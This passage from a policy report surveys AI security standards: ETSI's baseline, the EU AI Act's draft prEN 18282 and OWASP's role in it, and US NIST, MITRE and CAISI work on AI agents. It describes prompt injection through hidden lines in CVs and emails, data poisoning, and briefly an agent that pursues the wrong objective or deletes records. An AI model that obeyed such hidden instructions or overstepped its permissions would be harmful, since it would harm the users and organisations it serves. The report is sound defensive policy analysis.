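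These numbers don't show that OWASP had more influence on the text than the NCSC, whose guidelines have seven citations. According to the bibliography in the call for views, Mindgard, an AI security company, matched publications to principles. UK government officials used the results to show where the Code overlapped with existing work, not to identify the source of each provision. OWASP's ten citations were already in the 2024 draft, before DSIT rewrote much of the text.

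The references often stayed the same when the provisions changed. In the draft, the fourth principle was about considering AI-specific risks when deciding how users interact with a system. In the final Code it became a principle on human responsibility, with different provisions but the same four sources. ETSI later removed Microsoft and the consultancy Deloitte from the references but kept the provisions, although the British Code cites Microsoft under six principles, more than any other vendor, and Deloitte under four.

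The list of 25 references also omits the British Code, which supplied nearly every provision in the European Standard. The citation count therefore shows which documents the drafters thought useful to readers, but it can't show who shaped the text. The standard's wording and the commission to Sotiropoulos are better evidence of that.

Some references were also out of date. Mindgard's entry for OpenAI was the web page that introduced ChatGPT. ETSI replaced that page with the Preparedness Framework, but it still cites a 2022 draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework alongside the final version from 2023. It also cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although a 2025 edition existed when ETSI adopted the standard. Under ETSI's rules, a dated reference means only that edition, while an undated one means the latest version. The references to the OWASP AI Exchange and ATLAS are undated,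 so they stay current as OWASP and MITRE revise their work. The old edition of the NIST taxonomy does little harm, because no company needs it to meet the standard.

### Checking conformance and finding users

Sotiropoulos left out instructions for checking whether a company meets each provision, because standards bodies write those through a separate process. ETSI's specification for these checks is TS 104 216. The trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (15 January 2026) reported that ETSI was still developing it.

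ETSI has already published such a document for internet-connected consumer devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes it as a method for manufacturers and suppliers to assess products against baseline requirements. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says it makes test results comparable.

A similar method would work well for some AI provisions. An assessor can check that a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, or compare the email assistant's permissions with the tasks it performs. The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks is much harder to assess. ETSI would have to choose the attacks, the number of tries and an acceptable success rate, and then update the attacks as better ones appeared. Without these choices, two assessors could test the same product and reach opposite conclusions.

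The British Code may also lag behind the ETSI standard based on it. The government promised to update the Code to mirror ETSI's text, and techUK expected this "soon", but in May 2026 the government's web page listed no update since publication. The delay has little practical effect while the provisions are nearly identical, but it would matter more if ETSI revised the standard and the Code didn't follow.

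There is little evidence that organisations use the standard. Hall expects them to refer to it in internal policies, purchasing and supplier requirements, and to use it when they prepare for audits. ETSI's announcement lists vendors, integrators and operators as intended users. Neither names a company that has adopted it, and techUK described DSIT as still trying to raise awareness. In 2024, DSIT proposed monitoring how many organisations took up the Code's principles. Such figures would reveal more about the standard's effect than the number of countries that publish it.

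### No presumption of conformity

The standard doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Although it is called a "European Standard", nothing marks it as a harmonised standard. ETSI mentions no request from the European Commission in the foreword, and the Estonian catalogue entry described earlier lists no related law.

The British authors had the AI Act in mind. The NCSC presentation lists talks with CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC about turning the specification into a European Standard that would align with the Act. The notes on developers and operators help a company work out which of the Act's roles it might have. A company could also use its records from following the standard, such as its threat analysis and logs, to explain its security to a regulator, but it would have to show that these measures met the Act's requirements. CEN-CENELEC is writing a separate security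 standard to provide a presumption of conformity.

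## How does nonprofit work enter the EU AI Act's security standard?

OWASP has a seat on the committee that is writing the AI Act's security standard, and one of the leaders of its AI Exchange reports that material from the Exchange went into the text. If the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard, companies that follow it will get a presumption of conformity, which the ETSI baseline does not provide. The standard was still a draft in October 2026. It is hard to tell how much of the draft came from OWASP, because the Act fixes much of the structure and the drafters rewrote the text at the end of 2025 after a critical review by the European Commission.

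### From Article 15(5) to a presumption of conformity

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with safety components of some products. A program that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, though an ordinary email assistant rarely would. Both can be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text they process. For example, an applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the program to put that CV first.

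The Act doesn't specify how to test for this weakness or how much protection is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Commission describes most of the process in its published answers to common questions:

1. Request: the Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas of the Act, including cybersecurity.
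2. Drafting: a joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the text. Its Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity. Experts from industry, academia and civil society apply through their national standards bodies.
3. Public enquiry: national bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote.
4. Formal vote: national bodies vote again, on the revised text.
5. Publication: CEN and CENELEC issue the European Standard.
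6. Assessment: the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
7. Citation: the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard, Annex ZA, shows which clause covers which legal requirement.
8. Presumption of conformity: authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets those requirements.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator suspects that applicants can easily manipulate the recruitment program. If the developer followed a cited standard, the regulator has to show that the program still breaks the law. If the developer used another method, the developer has to show that the program satisfies Article 15(5). Companies may choose either route.

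The Commission sets the task at the beginning and decides at the end whether to cite the standard, but it writes none of the text. Its officials also attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, so they can object long before a standard is finished.

This process doesn't yet cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission refers their developers to a code of practice, but developers who follow it are not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

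### How OWASP joined the committee

OWASP's route into JTC 21 is unusually well documented because its board discusses such matters on a public mailing list. Van der Veer (2024), in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, told the board that OWASP's involvement had until then depended entirely on him. He represented the Netherlands in Working Group 5 and passed on material from the AI Exchange, for which he had assembled 35 experts.

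Some people involved in CEN and CENELEC's work had asked about OWASP's status, and van der Veer wrote that its role "wasn't always taken seriously" because it isn't an official standards body. In January 2024 OWASP applied to become a liaison organisation, an outside body that can read drafts, contribute and attend meetings but can't vote. The European countries voted on the application, and it passed after six weeks. OWASP then had to sign an agreement and pay about $700 a year for each working group it joined.

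The fee gave OWASP access to the working group's documents and meetings. Van der Veer could also bring colleagues or send a substitute, so the work no longer depended on one person's availability. He expected the group to treat OWASP's material as an official liaison's contribution rather than something "Rob and his team" had prepared.

He argued that the standards bodies needed outside experts on a difficult subject, and that a seat would bring OWASP recognition and motivate its members. OWASP had joined the AI work early enough to influence it. He also looked for openings in other working groups, but judged that the standards for two EU laws on connected products, the Radio Equipment Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, were already too far advanced for OWASP to have much influence.

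OWASP offered its AI material free of copyright and attribution requirements, so a committee could copy passages without asking permission or recording which sentences came from OWASP. This removes an obstacle for a standards body, which sells its documents and needs clear rights to the text.

### Fifteen months from "approved" to public enquiry

By February 2025, OWASP's effort seemed close to success. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, Van der Veer (2025) told the board that OWASP had contributed the AI Exchange's framework to the AI Act security standard and to ISO/IEC 27090, a planned international standard on AI security. He reported that the working group had approved the AI Act text, which had gone to the Commission and EU countries for consultation on 7 February. He expected the results on 7 March and proposed a press release presenting OWASP as a leader in practical AI standards.

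The public enquiry didn't start until May 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for which the European Trade Union Confederation provides the secretariat, followed the committee's work through the year. A JTC 21 task group reviews the newsletter, though it isn't an official statement by the committee. Its successive editions show how the date slipped:

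| Newsletter | State of the cybersecurity draft |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | JTC 21 had sent a provisional draft to the Commission in February, and the working group was dealing with the feedback |
| June 2025 | The group was still resolving comments and expected a public enquiry in July |
| September 2025 | The draft was due to go out for public consultation "shortly" |
| November 2025 | The group had shown the draft to the Commission before the planned enquiry |
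| December 2025 | The Commission had asked for a series of improvements, and the drafters were rewriting the text |

Van der Veer's message was more premature than wrong. The February consultation was an early check of provisional drafts of six standards, and the working group's approval most likely meant that the text was ready for comment. The text had not yet reached the public enquiry, the third of the eight steps.

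Some of the delay that followed came from coordination. ETUC reported in September that Working Group 5 was meeting the groups writing the standards on risk management and quality management. They had to agree on terms and decide how a security risk, such as a manipulated CV, would fit into a company's general risk assessment. Otherwise, two harmonised standards for the same law could have contained conflicting instructions for developers.

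The Commission's review then delayed the draft further. According to ETUC's newsletter, the text needed improvements before it could qualify as a harmonised standard and give a presumption of conformity, but the newsletter doesn't list the faults. The drafters began a "comprehensive redrafting" and planned to finish a new version before Christmas and resolve comments by the end of January 2026.

At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission's representatives blamed the delays across all the AI standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. This supports van der Veer's view that the committee needed outside help. But a harmonised standard needs requirements that match particular provisions of the law, whereas the AI Exchange can offer advice and leave readers to adapt it. OWASP's experts could help more with the technical content than with matching requirements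 to the law.

The Commission also confirmed in Copenhagen that it would assess every requested AI standard before its public enquiry. An early assessment can keep a committee from collecting comments on a text that the Commission would later refuse to cite, but the Commission and the committee may then settle important points before outsiders can read the draft.

### A shortcut past the formal vote

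By autumn 2025 the standards bodies had missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the August deadline in the Commission's revised request. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains the measures.

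One measure would have a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finish six of the most delayed drafts, then return them to the working groups for final comments. Another would let CEN and CENELEC publish a standard without the formal vote if national bodies had already voted for it at the public enquiry.

Under the second measure, if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A security researcher could therefore point out that a required test misses a common attack, and the standard could still be published with that test unchanged. If the Commission then cited that version, developers who relied on it would have a presumption of conformity until a corrected version replaced it.

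ETUC reported in November that some JTC 21 experts had concerns about the decision and that the committee's chair had a plan to take those concerns into account. CEN and CENELEC defended the decision as temporary and pointed out that the enquiry remained open to everyone. National bodies also voted only once on ETSI's baseline, but no legal presumption depended on that text.

### What the May 2026 draft contains

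The public draft is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. "EN" stands for European Standard and "pr" marks it as provisional. The 55-page draft applies to high-risk systems, but developers of other systems can also use it. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI, so developers need other guidance to secure ordinary servers and software, much as the ENISA study described at the start would suggest.

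The draft's main clauses require a developer to describe the system and the parts worth protecting, then identify vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks matter, choose measures, test them and document the result. For the recruitment program, the vulnerability is that the model may treat an applicant's text as an instruction. The threat is an applicant who exploits this with a hidden line, and the risk is that a weak candidate displaces a better one. Because the developer must then choose and test a measure against that risk, the draft is more demanding than a catalogue such as ATLAS, which leaves users to decide which defences apply to their product.

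The draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of five types of attack or weakness: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft uses "control" more narrowly than usual, to mean only measures that limit or contain an attack's consequences over time. In the illustrative examples below, someone has planted doctored applications in the recruitment program's training data.

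| Kind of measure | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept training records only from known sources |
| Detect | Look for a phrase that always goes with a high ranking |
| Respond | Stop using the affected version of the program |
| Resolve | Remove the doctored records and train the model again |
| Control | Have a person review the rankings, so that an undetected attack does less harm |

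The draft covers the five types of attack above in about 11 pages, but gives threats to generative models, including large language models, only about one page, with no separate headings for the five kinds of measure. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, so developers have agreed terms for attacks like the hidden line in the CV. Its definition of cybersecurity covers only attacks by malicious third parties.

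The testing clause is closer to current practice than the British Code, which dropped its recommendation of red teaming. The clause covers when to test during a system's life, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, leaks of confidential information and red teaming. The section on acceptance criteria fills only part of a page, so it can hardly set a pass mark for every kind of attack and product. Developers and assessors will probably have to set many of these themselves.

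The draft also allows a developer to use another measure if a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the developer justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because new attacks keep defeating old defences. However, two developers could claim to follow the same standard with quite different protection, so a regulator would have to examine their reasons.

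### How much of the draft came from OWASP?

The AI Act is the best-documented source of the draft's structure. Article 15(5) lists the five types of attack or weakness and the five kinds of measure, and the draft's scope repeats that passage almost word for word. The draft also takes most of its basic legal terms, such as "provider" and "deployer", from the Act. OWASP therefore had little room to influence the outline through the working group. Its contribution would have to be in the details, such as the choice of particular measures and tests.

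Wording from the AI Exchange could also reach the European standard indirectly, through ISO/IEC 27090. Van der Veer took part in work on both documents, and the European draft adapts its definition of data poisoning from the international one. The drafters changed manipulation of training data "to affect" a system's behaviour to manipulation "affecting" it, which shifts the emphasis from the attacker's purpose to the result. There is no public evidence that this definition followed the full route from the AI Exchange.

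The European draft's adapted definition of data poisoning covers manipulation of the data used to train a model and of data that the system uses or retrieves while running. The NIST taxonomy treats hostile instructions in retrieved material as indirect prompt injection, so a doctored document that the recruitment program looks up could count as both under the draft. The classification matters because the draft has a full set of five measures for data poisoning but not for prompt injection.

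Van der Veer's statements are good evidence that OWASP contributed, since he was in the working group and wrote to colleagues who could question him. They are weaker evidence of how much of OWASP's contribution the committee kept. He was reporting his own success and planning publicity, and the text he described in February 2025 went through months of comments and a comprehensive rewrite before publication.

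Outsiders have few ways to check. They can't compare versions of JTC 21's working drafts, which are confidential until the public enquiry. The public draft costs money in some places, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry, lists it from €149.80. A reader could compare it with the free AI Exchange, but similar wording wouldn't show which text came first, because van der Veer worked on both. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raised the wider concern about transparency in this process with the Commission.

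OWASP may have shaped provisions of the AI Act standard for which it waived any credit. The ETSI baseline, by contrast, cites OWASP many times, but there is little evidence that OWASP shaped its provisions.

### EN 18286 and the new deadlines

EN 18286 shows how the last steps work. This quality management standard sets out how AI providers should organise their work to meet Article 17 of the Act. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission wanted a new text because the older standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's. The same objection could apply to ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on AI security, so finishing it would not necessarily remove the need for prEN 18282.

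JTC 21 sent the Commission provisional drafts of the quality and cybersecurity standards in the same month, but the quality standard then progressed much faster. Its working group unanimously agreed on the text in October 2025.

| Step | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18282, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional draft sent to the Commission | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Public enquiry opened | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
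| Public enquiry closed | 22 January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Standard adopted | 12 July 2026 | Not by October 2026 |
| Cited in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Not by October 2026 |

The enquiry dates for the cybersecurity draft vary slightly by country. The Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 7 May and 6 July, while the German enquiry ran from 15 May to 15 July. ISO/IEC 27090 was also unfinished in May 2026. The European draft cited it that month as a Draft International Standard, a version that national bodies vote on before publication.

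EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that companies using the standard will have a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. That presumption doesn't extend to Article 15(5), so the recruitment program's developer could have a fully compliant quality system and still need to prove that the program resists manipulation.

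A lack of standards also helped delay the law's high-risk rules. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying their start to the availability of standards and other support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

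The quality standard took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited in late April 2027, about seven months before the recruitment program's deadline. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the cybersecurity text has already proved harder to write. Developers also need time to change their products and repeat their tests after the final version appears.

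If the standard isn't ready by the December deadline, Article 15(5) will apply without it, and every developer of a high-risk system will bear the burden of proving compliance.

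## How do US agencies and states use these frameworks?

US agencies use ATLAS and the OWASP lists mainly as background for voluntary guidance. Binding requirements come instead from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use, and from Defense Department contracts and a few state laws. Where these rules refer to outside frameworks, they tend to name those from NIST or ISO/IEC, or refer to recognised standards in general.

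### The preference for outside standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to look outside government for technical standards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, gives instructions for applying the Act in Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, which it revised in 2016. The circular requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in purchasing and regulation instead of standards written only for government, unless doing so would conflict with a law or be impractical. An agency that uses a government-only standard instead must explain why in a report sent to OMB through NIST.

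OMB wants to save the government the cost of writing its own standards and to draw on private expertise. Expertise is the stronger reason for AI security, because companies and independent researchers find many of the attacks.

The Circular's definition of a standard is wide enough to include terms, classifications and test methods, so a catalogue of attacks could qualify. The harder question is how its author reached agreement. OMB expects a voluntary consensus standards body to have five attributes:

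- Openness: interested parties can take part on equal terms, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives people time to review drafts and settles conflicting views impartially.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the parties reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

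ATLAS doesn't meet this definition, because MITRE can publish an entry without general agreement from contributors. OWASP's LLM list comes closer because practitioners vote on the risks, but it probably doesn't meet the definition either, since objections can go unanswered in a vote. ETSI's baseline fits better, because national standards bodies collected comments on it and then voted.

Agencies can still use ATLAS and the OWASP lists. If no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets an agency use a suitable document from another kind of body, write its own or ask a standards organisation to produce one. If a consensus standard exists but would be impractical, OMB asks agencies to consider other standards that are widely used in the market before using a government-only one. A department buying the email assistant could therefore ask bidders how they deal with each of OWASP's ten risks.

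The exception for "impractical" standards is also broad. It includes a standard that would be less useful than another or would fail to meet the agency's needs. OMB says agencies should weigh, among other factors, changes in technology since the standard's last revision, small companies' ability to comply, and fees that keep people from taking part in the drafting. Technological change can count heavily against a formal AI standard that took years to write. The Circular favors consensus standards but leaves agencies plenty of room to choose something newer.

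### MITRE as author and contractor

MITRE also contributes to government documents more directly than through ATLAS. One of the federally funded centres it runs, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, has since 2014 supported NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which works with companies to build and document examples of secure systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, Tom Clancy of MITRE and three NIST employees wrote the guidance on AI agents that the NCCoE project published on 27 October 2026.

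MITRE also contributed to NIST's early work on attacks. NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning had one author from NIST and four from MITRE. The 2025 taxonomy described at the start has six authors, none of whom works for MITRE.

NIST is therefore a customer of MITRE, so its citations of ATLAS are weaker evidence of independent approval than they may seem. MITRE has less to gain from a citation than a company with a product to sell. Federal purchasing rules require the operators of these centres to avoid organisational conflicts of interest and restrict them from competing with private companies. But MITRE depends on agencies for money, as its funding scare in 2025 showed, so it has a reason to keep them satisfied.

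### NIST's attack taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, gives agencies a common set of names for attacks. It has separate parts for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. The taxonomy describes attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by when in a system's life they happen. It also covers defences and their limits.

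Each kind of attack has a number. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.015. Unlike OWASP's identifiers, the number doesn't depend on a rank.

Cisco and Northeastern University influenced the text more directly as co-authors than they would have through a citation. The taxonomy overlaps heavily with ATLAS and OWASP's lists, but its main purpose is to give researchers and officials common terms for discussing attacks.

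In January 2026, CAISI used this vocabulary when it asked the public about the security of AI agents. Its request named indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and backdoors, and listed the taxonomy among the existing documents that might need additions for agents (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). It also covered harm that involves no attacker, where an uncompromised model pursues the wrong objective or satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their intent.

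### From a threat to a numbered control

Federal information security law and a mandatory NIST standard require federal agencies to select controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. A taxonomy doesn't prescribe what an agency should do, so a threat to AI systems influences an agency's security work much more once someone has connected it to a control in this catalogue.

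In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems, which select controls from SP 800-53 and adapt them. Its concept paper covered five situations: using generative AI such as a chatbot, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI.

The table shows how this could work for the email assistant by matching three steps of the attack to existing controls. The pairings are illustrative, and a real system would need more controls.

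| Step in the attack | ATLAS technique | OWASP risk | Control in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the hidden line as an instruction | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | Prompt Injection | SI-10, Information Input Validation |
| It uses its permission to send mail | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Excessive Agency | AC-6, Least Privilege |
| Passwords leave the department | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sensitive Information Disclosure | AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement |

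AC-6 is the easiest of the three to apply. It requires an organisation to give users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for their tasks. NIST wrote this for ordinary software, but an AI agent is such a process. An assessor can check the assistant's permissions without judging how the model will respond to a hostile message.

SI-10 is a poorer fit. Ordinary software can reject letters in a date field or a number outside the permitted range. The text of an email follows no such rules, so a filter can only estimate whether the hidden line is an attack. AC-4 offers some protection if the filter fails, for example by blocking messages to outside addresses, but the department would have to make exceptions if the assistant also answers the public.

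An overlay can also set values that SP 800-53 often leaves to the organisation. For example, control CA-8 requires penetration testing but lets the organisation choose how often to test and which systems to include. An overlay for agents could specify a test before each change of model and include indirect prompt injection in the test. Without such detail, two departments could apply the same control and do very different amounts of testing.

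An agency can use an overlay to adapt its own set of controls, but agencies don't all have to follow the overlay unless another authority requires it. The underlying controls are already mandatory for federal systems, so adding a threat to an overlay is more powerful than putting it in another stand-alone list of AI risks.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as managing access or detecting unusual activity. The profile is more general than the controls in SP 800-53, which give specific requirements for reaching such outcomes.

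The draft Profile covers three areas: "Secure" (protecting AI systems), "Defend" (using AI to protect an organisation) and "Thwart" (resisting attackers who use AI). A department might consult "Secure" for its AI email assistant, "Defend" for software that uses AI to sort security alerts, and "Thwart" for phishing emails that criminals write with AI. For each area, NIST suggests which of the Framework's outcomes to prioritise and adds considerations specific to AI.

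The Profile could help a manager divide a budget between these problems, while the overlays will be more useful to an engineer configuring the assistant. Companies that already use the Cybersecurity Framework can fit the Profile into their existing work, but using it is voluntary.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI put its work on agents under a common heading on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims:

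1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and promote US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support open-source protocols, the shared rules that let agents exchange information with each other and with other software.
3. Advance research on agents' security and identity, so that people can trust them in more parts of the economy.

The Initiative is partly a security programme and partly industrial policy. NIST hopes that common protocols will prevent a fragmented market and wants to secure American "dominance at the technological frontier". The security and industrial goals can support each other, since a buyer is more likely to use an agent that works safely with other products, but they can also conflict, for example if a stricter security check makes it harder to connect two companies' agents.

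According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It will also research how to identify agents and will develop security tests to guide protocol design and help consumers compare products. The National Science Foundation will fund the development and security of open-source projects through an existing programme.

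CAISI had begun collecting evidence before it announced the Initiative. NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 8 January and accepted responses until 9 March. NIST said the responses would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own research and tests. NIST also took comments until 2 April on a separate paper about agents' identity and permissions, and CAISI planned meetings from April on what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI.

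### What vendors and others told CAISI

Wallsten and Oh Lam, writing for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted more than 80 organisations and individuals that sent substantive comments. They link to filings from about 70 of them. Most of these are companies or trade associations, including Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, with a smaller group of universities, research organisations and public bodies.

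Neither MITRE nor OWASP is in that selection, but their work could still influence the inquiry because other organisations used it in their filings. The filings cited ATLAS and both OWASP lists alongside NIST and ISO/IEC documents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, used MITRE's ATT&CK and an OWASP Top 10 to study risks to agents' identities. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed extending ATLAS and creating a register of AI vulnerabilities like the CVE list.

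The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing documents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several others wanted NIST to add overlays or profiles for agents to SP 800-53, the Cybersecurity Framework and similar texts. Cybersecurity Dive reports that trade groups also asked for reference implementations, which are worked examples that developers can study, and for links between new guidance and older NIST publications. Extending the existing documents would save companies from satisfying two separate systems. It would also suit companies that have already invested in the existing systems, so their agreement doesn't prove that extension is the safest choice.

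There was also wide agreement about indirect prompt injection. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, adapted from the filing by Perplexity, a company that runs agents for millions of users, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents upset older assumptions about the separation of code from data, the limits of a program's authority and the predictability of its behavior. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all wanted at least one deterministic check outside the model, meaning one that always gives the same answer in the same circumstances. For example, a rule that blocks mail to outside addresses works even if the model follows a hidden instruction to send it.

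Some of these companies sell security products, but the results of the Gray Swan contest support their point. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations, cited attacks that adapted to defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. A model's tendency to refuse hostile instructions may reduce successful attacks, but it is a poor final safeguard.

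The filers differed more over the details:

- Cognition, which makes an AI programmer, wanted each agent to run in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. Containers, a lighter alternative, share the core of the operating system, so an attacker who breaks through it can reach the others.
- Docusign wanted human approval for actions with large consequences and gave the example of an agent renewing a $1 million contract without a check.
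- Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. For an agent with 1,000 tasks a day, the first figure means about one failure a day and the second about one every 100 days.
- Anthropic and Microsoft wanted the government to update its definition of a security incident, because the existing rules don't fit an agent that has permission to act and then causes harm.

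Anthropic and Microsoft have identified a gap. Suppose the email assistant deletes a department's records while trying to tidy a mailbox. Nobody broke in, and the account had permission to delete files, so a team that looks only for unauthorised access could miss the event or treat it as an ordinary fault.

Companies had the most obvious commercial stake in agent identity. Okta, Twilio and GoDaddy each proposed ways for software to recognise an agent and check what it may do, and each sells related services. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST chooses one design, every competitor may have to build around it. They don't think one company is likely to dominate for now, because the filers work on many different parts of an agent system. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned that rules written with a giant cloud company's resources in mind could shut out small developers.

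CAISI published its own summary of the responses as NIST AI 800-5 in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that AI agents present new threats and that security concerns are holding back their use. Commenters thought basic security principles still applied but needed adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information, and support for standards. Because respondents chose to take part, they may not represent everyone who uses agents.

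### New guidance on identity and incidents

NIST next addressed agents' identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second part of a series from the NCCoE project, introduced ten principles for designers. The project had received more than 600 responses to its earlier concept paper, according to Biometric Update, and used them to shape the principles.

The central idea is to treat each agent as a separate, accountable user. The email assistant would have its own identity and a record of who started it, instead of using an employee's password. Its permissions would be minimal and temporary, and the department could withdraw them. A person would have to approve higher-stakes actions. The assistant would leave a log it could not alter, so investigators could reconstruct what it had done.

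NIST also wants to keep an agent's permissions separate from the model's choice of actions. It says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The separation defends against the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse permissions that the attacker doesn't have. In the email attack, the stranger can't read the mailbox but gets the assistant to do it. An independent check could refuse the assistant's request to forward passwords, however the hidden text had affected the model.

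These principles directly address what many filers asked for, but they are not yet complete instructions. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully satisfy all ten. The NCCoE plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide. It will also share what it learns with the bodies that write formal standards. Work that a MITRE employee helped write may later reach those bodies through NIST.

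A second October document covers incidents that occur while developers train and test models, the problem behind the break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, which include watching for unexpected behaviour, shutting it down, confirming that containment works before agents resume, and notifying the government. NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May, before the Hugging Face attack in July. By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

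The practices would give OpenAI or Irregular a better procedure for the next incident, and they address the uninstructed actions that Anthropic and Microsoft thought older definitions missed. But they are voluntary for developers, including the step of telling the government.

### Binding rules, contracts and promises

The following table separates the documents by their own legal position.

| Document | Who has to follow it? | Source of its force |
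|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Federal agencies | Federal information security law |
| SP 800-171, a related list for contractors | Defence contractors that handle certain protected information | Contract clauses |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | State law, with fines for large developers |
| Texas's HB 149 | Developers and operators within its scope | State law; following a NIST framework can help a company's defence |
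| NIST's attack taxonomy, draft Cyber AI Profile, identity principles and incident practices | Nobody | Voluntary use |
| ATLAS and the OWASP lists | Nobody | Voluntary use, unless a contract names them |
| White House accord | Six companies have promised to follow it | No legal force |

Defence contracts extend general NIST controls to private companies. NIST derived SP 800-171 from SP 800-53 to protect government information on contractors' systems, and the Defense Department's contract rules require companies that handle this information to apply SP 800-171. Since November 2025, the department has also been phasing a further check into its contracts, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). At CMMC's second level, companies must meet 110 requirements from SP 800-171.

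One of these requirements is least privilege, the same principle as AC-6. If a contractor lets the email assistant process protected defence information, it has to limit the assistant's access, even though the requirement doesn't mention AI. A company that breaks the rule can put its contract at risk. The rule is a binding counterpart to the central advice on permissions in ATLAS and OWASP, whether or not the department cites them.

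In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI and machine-learning technology it buys, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. Defence purchasing rules could then cover threats such as data poisoning. Congress left the detailed requirements to the department.
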